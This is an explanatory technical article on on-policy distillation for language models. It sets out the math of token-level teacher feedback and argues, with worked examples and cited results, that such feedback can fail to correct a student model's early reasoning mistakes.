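# How token-by-token teacher feedback can hide a student model's early mistakes

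## How a student model learns from a teacher's score on every token

On-policy distillation trains a language model, the student, on answers it has written itself. A second and usually stronger model, the teacher, scores every token (a small piece of text) in each answer. Several laboratories used the method to train their models in 2025 and 2026, partly because it can cost far less than reinforcement learning. However, the method may miss some early mistakes. The teacher scores each token based on everything before it, so if it misses a mistake near the start, the rest of the answer can look sensible and still lead to a wrong result.

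A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. At each position, the model takes as input the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. A complete answer written this way is an *attempt* (papers also call it a rollout or a trajectory). This process never erases tokens, so even if the model writes "wait, that's wrong" and starts over, the mistake stays in the prefix and every later probability depends on it.

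### Four ways to train

| Method | Who writes the text | Who judges it | Signals from a text of N tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of teacher text | The teacher | Nobody: the text itself is the target | N |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher, token by token | N |
| Self-distillation | The student | The same model with extra information in view | N |
| Reinforcement learning from an outcome check | The student | An automatic test of the finished answer | 1 |

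Imitation is the simplest way for a student model to learn from a teacher. The teacher writes solutions, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each token in them. The student gets a target at every position, but always after a prefix the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own prefixes, and once it makes an error the teacher never makes, its training offers no example of what to do next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

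Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the student practises on its own attempts. An *outcome check* compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the finished program, and gives the whole attempt a single reward. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a common method, which samples several attempts at the same problem and credits each attempt as a whole with its reward minus the group's average. *On-Policy Distillation*, Kevin Lu's October 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the drawback with a student that learns "21" was the wrong answer but not which step went wrong.

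In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model judges it. The teacher runs once over the student's text, without writing any of its own, and returns the probability it would have given each token at that point. Training then compares the two models' probabilities at each position. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning gets a fixed number of bits from an attempt regardless of length, while distillation gets a number that grows with length. Distillation needs no answer key, and the student can learn from unfinished attempts.

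Self-distillation doesn't require a stronger model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes versions in which the teacher is the student's own model with a solution, a demonstration or feedback added to its prompt. This creates other problems, because the student won't have that extra information when it answers alone.

### Measuring the gap between student and teacher

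The basic quantity is the *token log-ratio*. For the token that the student actually drew, it is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's:

$$r = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})$$

Training makes the token more likely after that prefix if the value is positive and less likely if it is negative.

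In this example, the student is solving a word problem in which a crate holds 12 bottles, and it has just written "Each crate holds". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token log-ratio | Share of reverse KL | Share of forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.470 | −0.235 | +0.376 |
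| 15 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.386 | +0.555 | −0.139 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.320 | 0.237 |

If the student draws "15", the log-ratio is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.386, and training makes "15" less likely. If it draws "12", training makes "12" more likely. If it draws "20", the log-ratio is zero and training doesn't push "20" either way, because both models give it the same probability, even though it is just as wrong as "15".

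The last two columns add the disagreement up over all the tokens. Both totals are Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL for short, and they differ in whose probabilities do the weighting:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)} \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

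In the example, the reverse KL comes mainly from "15", which the student gives more probability than the teacher does, and the forward KL comes mainly from "12", which the student gives too little. Reverse KL is the usual choice in on-policy distillation, and it is practical because the log-ratio of a single drawn token, with its sign flipped, is an unbiased estimate of it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this sampled-token version as the most common in earlier work. Other versions need more computation because they compare the two models on the student's *k* most likely tokens or on the whole vocabulary. Song and Zheng point out that, in the sampled-token version, lowering a bad token's probability does not show the student what to write instead, and a good token that the student almost never draws gets little direct help.

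Neither formula includes the correct answer. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse-KL reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always corresponds to text to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true, but it guarantees only that the student agrees with the teacher at a given prefix. The teacher may be wrong, or the prefix may already contain a mistake.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

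The idea of correcting a learner in situations its own actions create predates large language models. Song and Zheng trace it to DAgger, an imitation-learning method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011. Two 2023 papers established the approach for language models. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimised reverse KL over whole sequences, so the training signal for each token included its effect on later prefixes. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, matched next-token distributions position by position and let the experimenter choose the divergence and the share of student-written text.

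Laboratories seem to have taken notice of on-policy distillation because it used less compute than reinforcement learning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate teacher text and compared two ways of training it further on mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 and used 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the score from 55.0 to 74.4 and used 1,800 GPU hours.

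Thinking Machines Lab then reproduced the effect with its own code. A student that had imitated 400,000 teacher solutions scored 60% on the same competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The post estimates that reaching 70% by further imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times more compute. The lower figure applies when the teacher's solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. Lu extrapolated the imitation baseline from the trend of the earlier training rather than running it. In a separate experiment, distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. The teacher there was a model that reinforcement learning had just produced, and the student was the model from which that training had started. The figure therefore compares the compute needed to find a strategy with the compute needed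 to copy it. That comparison is relevant to a laboratory that already has a good teacher, but it omits most of the compute that a laboratory without one would need.

The Qwen team used the method to make small models out of large ones. Later adopters mostly use it to merge specialists. They train separate models for fields such as mathematics, coding and search, often by reinforcement learning, and then have each one teach a single student in its own field. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it reached only 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. Z.ai uses distillation as the last stage of *GLM-5*, to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. DeepSeek merged more than ten teachers for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and NVIDIA ran two rounds for *Nemotron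 3 Ultra* (2026). Moonshot AI distilled nine experts into Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes by Diogenes. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026), among the newest examples, has four teachers and uses forward KL on the student's own text. *K2-Horizon*, also from November 2026, instead merges its experts by combining their weights directly.

These laboratories disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek's engineers compute the full-vocabulary reverse KL because, they say, the sampled-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on merging several teachers, found little difference between the sampled-token version and a top-*k* version when the teachers came from the same original model as the student. When the researchers swapped in a stronger mathematics teacher from a different original model, the AIME 2025 score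 fell from 51.5 to 45.6 with sampled tokens, and to 0.9 with top-*k*. NVIDIA's engineers had a milder version of this problem. They suspect that a teacher's scores are less reliable on text unlike its own, and they now have the student imitate some of the teacher's training data first. Their concern also applies to early mistakes, because a good teacher would seldom have written a prefix that contains an error.

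There is a further difference that matters more here, namely whether anything tests the final answer while distillation is under way. In the MiMo-V2-Flash recipe the default is yes. Each token's credit is its log-ratio plus a weighted term from the outcome check:

$$\text{credit} = r + \alpha \cdot A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Others leave the second term out. *Motif 3* (2026), which merges seven specialists, switches off the environment's grading for this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which merges twelve, uses the KL term as the whole objective, and *GLM-5* replaces the outcome-based credit with the log-ratio. Outcome checks may well have shaped the teachers in these pipelines, so some of that information reaches the student indirectly. But when the student fails a problem during distillation, only the teacher's token scores can correct it.

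### The question in one arithmetic problem

Go back to the crates. A crate holds 12 bottles, a shop receives 4 crates, and 5 bottles break. How many are left? The answer is 43. The student writes:

1. Each crate holds 15 bottles.
2. 4 × 15 = 60.
3. 60 − 5 = 55, so 55 bottles are left.

Only line one is wrong. Lines two and three follow correctly from it, and an outcome check would fail the attempt without identifying the error.

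With the probabilities in the table above, the teacher penalises the error "15" with a log-ratio of −1.386, so it hardly matters that the later lines go uncorrected. The method also worked as intended in a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, where the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because by then it was "entirely predictable conditional on the whole preceding sequence".

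Now suppose the teacher fails to detect the misreading, perhaps because the wording is confusing, and gives "15" the same probability as the student, 0.4. The log-ratio in line one is then zero. In line two, after "4 × 15 =", a competent teacher might give "60" a probability of 0.99. If the student gives it 0.98, the log-ratio is about 0.01, and line three is similar. The student therefore gets almost no correction for a wrong attempt. This is the *weak form* of what can be called *laundering*, in which the token-by-token loss barely penalizes text built on an unflagged mistake.

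In the *strong form*, the loss reinforces such text. Suppose the student gives "60" a probability of only 0.7, against the teacher's 0.99. The log-ratio is ln(0.99/0.7), or +0.35, so training makes the continuation more likely. That alone is harmless, even useful, because 4 × 15 is 60. The damage would come at the start of line two, if the student had some chance of writing "Wait, the problem says 12" and the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did to carrying on without the correction. The positive score for carrying on would make the student less likely to check its own work. Worse, the teacher might give the misreading itself a higher probability than the student does. If the teacher gave "15" a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.4, the score would be +0.41, and the student would learn the mistake directly.

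## Why the training loss can overlook an early mistake

The crate problem is invented, and one invented case doesn't show that real training overlooks mistakes in the same way. For that, four things have to be true:

1. Students make early mistakes.
2. The teacher often gives the mistaken token a probability close to the student's.
3. After the mistake, the teacher scores continuations of the flawed text.
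4. No term of the loss refers to the final answer.

A student's mistake matters here only if it changes the final answer, the student doesn't correct it, and a good deal of text follows it. A mistake in the last line of a solution leaves almost no later text for the teacher to misjudge.

Whether the loss overlooks an early mistake depends mostly on whether the teacher agrees with the student where the mistake occurs. A clear penalty there would make the scores on the rest of the attempt matter much less. The two models may agree because they share a misreading, as with the crates, or because no single token is wrong, as in a proof that leaves out a case but contains no false sentence.

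After an early mistake, the teacher scores the flawed text by construction. But the argument also depends on the later scores doing little to help the student correct the mistake, and only experiments can settle that. The scores may do little because the teacher may give a high probability to text that continues the mistake.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem, which arises even when the teacher favours a correction. Suppose that after "Each crate holds 15 bottles." the teacher gives a high probability to "Wait". The student has already written "4 × 15" there, and its text doesn't change while the teacher scores it. The next prefix therefore ends in "4" rather than "Wait", and the teacher may favour "Wait" again. The student is repeatedly encouraged to begin a correction but isn't shown how to finish one. In the sampled-token version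 it gets even less, only a lower score for what it wrote. Jiang and colleagues accept that the encouragement has some value, since a student that writes "Wait" may complete the correction by itself.

The loss in pure distillation has no term for the final answer, unlike recipes that add an outcome check, such as MiMo-V2-Flash's. Switching from reverse to forward KL doesn't change this. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that forward KL reinforces the teacher's choices whether or not they improve the student's final result. The best objection to this argument is that the missing term would matter less if the teacher's probabilities already reflected which tokens lead to correct answers. Assessing that objection requires some mathematics.

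If all four conditions hold, the weak form of laundering follows. The strong form also requires the teacher to give the mistake, or the uncorrected continuation, a *higher* probability than the student does.

### What the token-level update leaves out

If an early mistake makes the rest of the attempt go badly, later tokens may get poor scores even when the teacher misses the mistake itself. The exact gradient of the reverse KL between whole answers passes some of that penalty back to the early token that caused the trouble, but the update in most current implementations doesn't.

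Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, derive both. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $c_t$ for the prefix before it, $T$ for the number of tokens and $r_t$ for the token log-ratio. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the reverse KL between the two models' whole answers is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\big[\log p_{\text{student}}(y) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

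Now write $g_t$ for the gradient of $\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)$, which is the direction in which the student's parameters have to move to make that token more likely. The direction that lowers the KL is

$$-\nabla \text{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)\Big]$$

This expression multiplies every token's direction by every score in the attempt. The products that pair a token with an *earlier* score average to zero. The prefix has already settled the earlier score by the time the student draws the token, and $g_t$ averages to zero over the possible draws because the probabilities must always add up to one. That leaves each token with its own score and the later ones:

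$$-\nabla \text{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r_t + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r_k\Big) g_t\Big]$$

The token-level update keeps $r_t$ and drops the inner sum:

$$\text{token-level update} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, g_t\Big]$$

*Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortcut as moving the gradient inside the expectation. The update treats the student's prefixes as fixed and improves the match between the two models at each one. It ignores that a different token would have led to different prefixes. Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position, as DeepSeek does, removes the noise from scoring a single sampled token but still leaves out the later terms.

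Noise is also the reason for dropping them. Suppose no score is larger than $B$ in size and no $g_t$ is longer than $G$. The token-level update adds up $T$ products, so its length is at most $TBG$ and its variance is at most $T^2B^2G^2$. The sequence-level update multiplies one sum of $T$ terms by another, so its length is at most $T^2BG$ and its variance is at most $T^4B^2G^2$. If an attempt becomes ten times longer, the first variance bound rises by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000. Real variance may be far below either bound, so the bounds alone don't show that the sequence-level update is unusable.

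Fu and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the score of a token *n* places later by γⁿ. Setting γ to zero gives the token-level update, and setting it to one restores the later terms in full. A network with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line towards one of two targets. With γ at zero, the point moved towards the target in both tasks for all three random seeds. With γ at one, it often settled elsewhere. In several runs with γ at 0.75 or one, the variance stayed at least ten times higher than with smaller values of γ.

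Moving a point along a line is much simpler than writing a proof, but Thinking Machines Lab had a similar experience with language models. Lu acknowledges that a discount factor above zero is more correct mathematically, but reports that it didn't improve performance in practice. Leaving later feedback out of an early token's loss is therefore a deliberate tradeoff. It gives the student a steadier signal but ignores how that token affects what comes after it.

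### Why restoring the later terms may not help

A small example suggests that the missing terms are not the problem, and that accepting the extra noise to include them would not fix it.

Suppose the student reaches a token that determines whether it solves the problem correctly. It gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The right token leads to a careful solution of 600 tokens and the wrong one to a quick solution of 200. On both branches, the KL between the two models averages 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). The expected total KL over the later tokens is 6 nats on the right branch and 2 on the wrong one.

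The token-level scores are ln(0.7/0.6) and ln(0.3/0.4). The sequence-level scores subtract the later KL from these. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare their effects. It shows that several training methods push on a token in proportion to the student's probability for the token times the difference between the token's score and the average score at that position. The methods differ only in what they use as the score. For reinforcement learning with an outcome check, the score is the chance that the student reaches a correct answer after that token. The last row of the table assumes that this chance is 80% on the right branch and 10% on the wrong one.

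| Score used | Right token | Wrong token | Push on the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level log-ratio | +0.154 | −0.288 | +0.106 |
| Log-ratio minus later KL | −5.85 | −2.29 | −0.854 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.168 |

The token-level update mildly favours the right token, while the sequence-level update strongly favours the wrong one. Both sequence-level scores are negative, but the wrong token's score of −2.29 is above the average of −4.42, so that token gains probability over many draws. If the student's later behaviour stayed the same, the sequence-level loss would be lowest when the student picked the right token only 4% of the time.

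Restoring the later terms penalises a token for how much the student and teacher disagree after it, whether or not the attempt fails. Here, the two models disagree more on the correct branch because it is longer. The same thing could happen if the correct method were harder for the student to carry out the way the teacher would.

The later KL could instead be higher on the wrong branch, if the teacher repeatedly favoured a correction that the student didn't write. Swapping the 6 and the 2 gives scores of −1.85 for the right token and −6.29 for the wrong one, so the later terms would then strongly favour the right token. Whether the sequence-level update is useful therefore depends on whether the teacher and student disagree more on branches that fail. The perverse result also fades as the student improves, because later KL shrinks on both branches. When it reaches zero, the best choice is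 to match the teacher's 70%.

Armandpour and colleagues also measured how well the token-level signal agrees with the chance of success. They sampled many completions from two small students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, to estimate how often each possible next token led to a correct answer. They then compared the direction that would most improve the student's success with the direction in which distillation pushed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). The students answered BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about short passages and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions.

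The averages were positive but close to zero. Across the four combinations of student and test, they ranged from 0.028 to 0.058 on failed attempts and from 0.001 to 0.012 on successful ones, though for the larger student on MMLU the difference was too small to rule out chance. On average, distillation pushed failing students weakly in the right direction, which is evidence against the idea that it generally pushes them the wrong way.

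The measure is less informative about mistakes that the teacher doesn't flag. The researchers concentrated much of their sampling on tokens where the teacher and student disagreed most, but laundering begins where the two models agree. The measure also records only the direction of a push, not its size, so a negligible correction in a helpful direction can still score well. Averaging over a failed attempt also mixes the tokens before the mistake with those after it.

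### When the teacher's probabilities reflect the outcome

The best objection to the four-premise argument is that the teacher's probabilities may already contain information about outcomes. If reinforcement learning has taught the teacher to favour tokens that lead to correct answers, its probabilities reflect those outcomes even though the loss has no term for them.

In one idealised case this is exactly true. Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a *reference model* and rewards success while penalising departure from that model:

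$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective, $\pi^*$, satisfies the following at every token:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})} = \frac{Q(\text{prefix}, \text{token}) - V(\text{prefix})}{\beta}$$

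$V$ is the value of the prefix and $Q$ is its value once the token is added. As Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out, both depend only on how the *reference* model would fare from that point. With a reward of 0 or 1, if the reference model has a chance $s$ of reaching a correct answer, the value is

$$\beta \ln\!\big(1 + s\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big)$$

So the log-ratio is positive for a token that improves the chance of success and negative for one that harms it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) identifies this log-ratio with the *optimal advantage*, reinforcement learning's standard measure of how much better an action is than the average alternative.

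In the crates example, suppose the reference model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.4, and reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after "12" and never after "15". With $\beta$ at 0.25, the ideal teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.987 and "15" only 0.013. A student that still behaves like the reference model gets a score of −3.40 for writing "15". This teacher rates the mistake as much less likely than the student does, so the argument for laundering, which depends on the two probabilities being about equal, fails at that token.

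The tokens after the mistake are a different matter. The student's score splits into two parts:

$$r = \frac{Q - V}{\beta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})}$$

Only the first part contains information about the outcome. If the reference model can't reach a correct answer from the flawed prefix, then $s$ is zero whatever token comes next. $Q$ and $V$ are also zero, so the first part vanishes and the ideal teacher's probabilities are identical to the reference model's. A student that started as a different model therefore learns to continue the failed solution as the reference model would, while one that started as the reference model and hasn't changed gets a score of exactly zero on every remaining token.

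This depends on the mistake being unrecoverable. Suppose that after "15" the reference model writes "Wait" 1% of the time, and that it succeeds in 90% of those cases but never otherwise. The ideal teacher then gives "Wait" a probability of 33%. If the reference model writes "Wait" only once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is about 0.5%. The ideal teacher can therefore give a strong correction when the chance of recovery is slim, but not when it is negligible. Even when the teacher gives "Wait" 33%, the student is slow to benefit, because the push towards "Wait" is multiplied by the student's own probability for it. A student that starts at 1% gets a first push of about 0.04, less than half of the mild push towards the right token in the two-branch example.

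With such a teacher, the sequence-level loss also looks much better. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) restates a standard identity:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$J$ is the objective above, success minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Every nat of disagreement between whole answers then corresponds to a definite loss in $J$. If the ideal teacher produced the numbers in the two-branch example, the student, with its present skill at finishing, really would score worse under $J$ after choosing the right token. The later terms would accurately measure the student's current prospects, but they would still be a poor guide to what it should learn in the long run.

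How close real teachers come to this ideal is unclear. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for *some* reward, so being optimal isn't enough. The reward has to be the correctness of the answer, and training has to bring the teacher close to the optimum for that reward. A teacher that learned by imitating another model's solutions may meet neither condition.

The same paper offers some encouraging evidence for the objection. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between whole summaries, with no labels for individual words. They then inserted two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's log-ratios against its reference model identified both errors, including the second, which came after the text had already gone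 wrong. However, this is one example with glaring errors, and neither error followed logically from the other, as the later lines of a flawed calculation do.

A related result applies to any teacher, ideal or not. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that ordinary distillation is mathematically the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the reward is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

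and reward and penalty have equal weight. Any model can serve as the reference, because it cancels out of the total. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same equivalence for a single prefix. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does without a reference model and treats the teacher's log-probability as the reward, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. These results can make distillation sound closer to outcome-based training than it is. The reward in them is the teacher's preference, and it reflects correctness only as far as the teacher does.

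Yang and colleagues use the equivalence to build generalised on-policy distillation (G-OPD), which multiplies the reward by a factor λ. Ordinary distillation sets λ to 1. A larger λ trains the student to go beyond the teacher, in the direction that leads from the reference model to the teacher. In their test, the student was a 4-billion-parameter model and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across four competition benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.0, the student averaged 46.5 with ordinary distillation, and the student averaged 48.0 with a λ of 1.25. A λ of 1.5 could make training unstable.

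Increasing λ does little to correct unflagged mistakes. If the teacher and the reference model give a mistaken token the same probability, the reward is zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 leaves it at zero. If the teacher's training happened to make the mistake more likely, a larger λ amplifies the error.

### If the student matched the teacher everywhere

There is another reason for optimism, and it doesn't require an ideal teacher. Wei and colleagues show that the gap between the two models' success rates can't exceed a sum of their disagreements on the student's own prefixes:

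$$\big|\text{success}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{success}_{\text{student}}\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}_t}$$

$\text{KL}_t$ is the reverse KL at position $t$. If it is zero at every prefix the student reaches, the student and teacher have the same success rate. A teacher that fails 10% of problems then produces a student that also fails 10%, and the student makes each mistake as often as the teacher does. The token-level and sequence-level losses are then both zero. So laundering can add errors to the teacher's only while $\text{KL}_t$ is above zero at some prefix the student reaches, either during training or because training stops before reaching zero.

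The bound gives little reassurance, because even tiny disagreements add up. With a KL of 0.0001 nats at each of 1,000 positions, the right-hand side is about 7, which is useless as a limit because success rates can differ by at most 1. Applying the underlying inequality to whole answers gives a tighter limit of 0.22. But that limit also becomes useless once the total disagreement reaches 2 nats, and the student in the two-branch example is at 4.4. A student may do far better than these limits guarantee, but a low loss per token doesn't prove that its success rate is close to the teacher's.

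A student can fall short of the limit because it is too small to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, but size can't be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7 on the four benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 8.8 to 23.1 and a 4-billion-parameter student from 15.4 to 42.6. The same 4-billion-parameter model had reached 46.5 under the weaker teacher of its own size, so it had the capacity to score above 42.6.

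Training can also stop or stall before the student closely matches the teacher. In the main experiment of Fu and colleagues, the teacher was a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter student, so an exact match was possible. After 400 updates, the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks had risen from 28.2 to 36.4, while the teacher's was 56.0. Excluding some formatting tokens that the two models split differently raised the student's average to 40.7, still more than 15 points below the teacher's. This teacher had learned by imitating long solutions, whereas the 4-billion-parameter teacher, which its student did match, had been trained from that student by reinforcement learning. A teacher that has moved less far from the student may be easier to match, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

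The last obstacle is that, until the student closely matches the teacher, it keeps writing prefixes that the teacher would rarely write. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher's scores could be unreliable on such prefixes. Tokens kept a high teacher probability even after the student had fallen into a repetition loop, and the gap between the two models' log-probabilities became more erratic later in an attempt. These unreliable scores would do no extra harm to a perfectly matched student, which would reach such prefixes only as rarely as the teacher does. But a partly matched student reaches them more often, and it has learned how to continue them from a teacher that has seen little text of that kind.

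## What research on exposure bias says about continuing from one's own errors

The harm a flawed prefix does depends on whether the model can still reach a correct answer from it. Researchers who taught programs to drive and play games worked out the theory of this problem before large language models existed. Recent experiments have measured how often language models recover, with results ranging from almost never to almost always.

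### How mistakes add up when a learner copies an expert

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert, for example in a 3D racing game. Such a learner trains only on situations the expert gets into. Suppose it picks a wrong action in those situations with probability ε, and a race lasts T steps, each with a loss of at most 1. One wrong turn can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case the learner then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to errors on up to T steps, so the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

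*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes DAgger as a remedy. The learner chooses the actions, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there. The next version of the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. If the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the learner reaches, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. The constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a driving task, for example, u is small if the expert can steer back onto the track within a few steps.

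These bounds apply to a loss added up over every step, whereas an outcome check scores the attempt once, at the end. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, no mistake can add more than 1. The bound for copying then shrinks from T²ε to Tε, and u is at most 1. With 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0005, the student writes an average of 0.5 wrong tokens per attempt.

| The student trains on | Effect of a wrong token | Bound on lost accuracy |
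|---|---|---|
| The teacher's prefixes | The answer fails | 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 |
| Its own prefixes | The answer fails even if the teacher takes over (u = 1) | 1,000 × 0.0005 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Its own prefixes | The teacher still recovers 95% of the time (u = 0.05) | 1,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.025 |

By this measure, on-policy data helps only to the extent that mistakes are recoverable. The table slightly favors on-policy data because it uses the same ε throughout, and a student may find it harder to reach 0.0005 on its own messier prefixes than on the teacher's. The table also leaves out a constant in the full guarantee for DAgger. More rounds of training shrink that constant, but it could make the bound useless for a task where the total loss can't exceed 1.

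The proof contains something more informative than the bound. Imagine that the student writes the first few tokens of an answer and the teacher finishes it. Moving the handover one token later changes the failure rate by the cost of letting the student choose that token. Adding up these changes, from an answer written wholly by the teacher to one written wholly by the student, gives

$$\text{failure}_{\text{student}} = \text{failure}_{\text{teacher}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[F(c_t, \text{student's token}) - F(c_t, \text{teacher's token})\big]$$

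Here $c_t$ is a prefix the student wrote, and $F$ is the chance that the answer fails if the teacher finishes it after that token. Since this is an equation, the loss depends on the average harm from a wrong token rather than the worst case. If one wrong token in ten is fatal and the rest are harmless, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 0.5, but the student loses only 0.05.

The equation also guarantees little about mistakes that the teacher doesn't flag. A token counts as "wrong" only if the teacher wouldn't have chosen it. If the teacher misreads the crate problem in the same way as the student, the student's "15" adds nothing to the sum, and the error is already part of the teacher's own failure rate. Once even the teacher can't rescue an answer, $F$ is 1 whatever comes next, so every later term is zero. The student could match the teacher perfectly from there on without solving any more problems.

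### When copying the teacher's text is enough

For years, the T²ε result was the main theoretical argument against pure copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the argument is weaker than it looked. They analyse copying with the logarithmic loss, which is how language models normally learn from a teacher's text. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss from copying is at most

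$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the highest possible total reward, which is 1 for an answer scored at the end. $n$ is the number of expert solutions, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the student's architecture can represent. The length of the answer doesn't appear. A similar result holds for experts that choose at random, as language models do, but the loss falls more slowly as $n$ grows.

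The proof uses the chance that the student and the expert differ anywhere in a whole answer. This chance is the same whichever of them writes the answer, because their text is identical until they first differ. So a student that rarely departs from the expert anywhere in the expert's solutions will also rarely depart from it in its own.

This is consistent with the 0.5 in the table. A student that still has a 0.0005 chance of a fatal token at each of 1,000 positions can lose that much. Foster and colleagues change the estimate of how much training it takes to reduce that chance. A longer solution gives the student more opportunities for mistakes but also more tokens to learn from, and under their conditions the two effects cancel out.

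Their first condition is that the student uses the same parameters at every position, as the transformers behind today's language models do. The second is that the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which probably isn't true of a 1.7-billion-parameter student learning from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. If the student can't get its error per token below some minimum, the standard bound again grows with length. In one of their experiments, where a model had to close a sequence of open brackets, the loss increased with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

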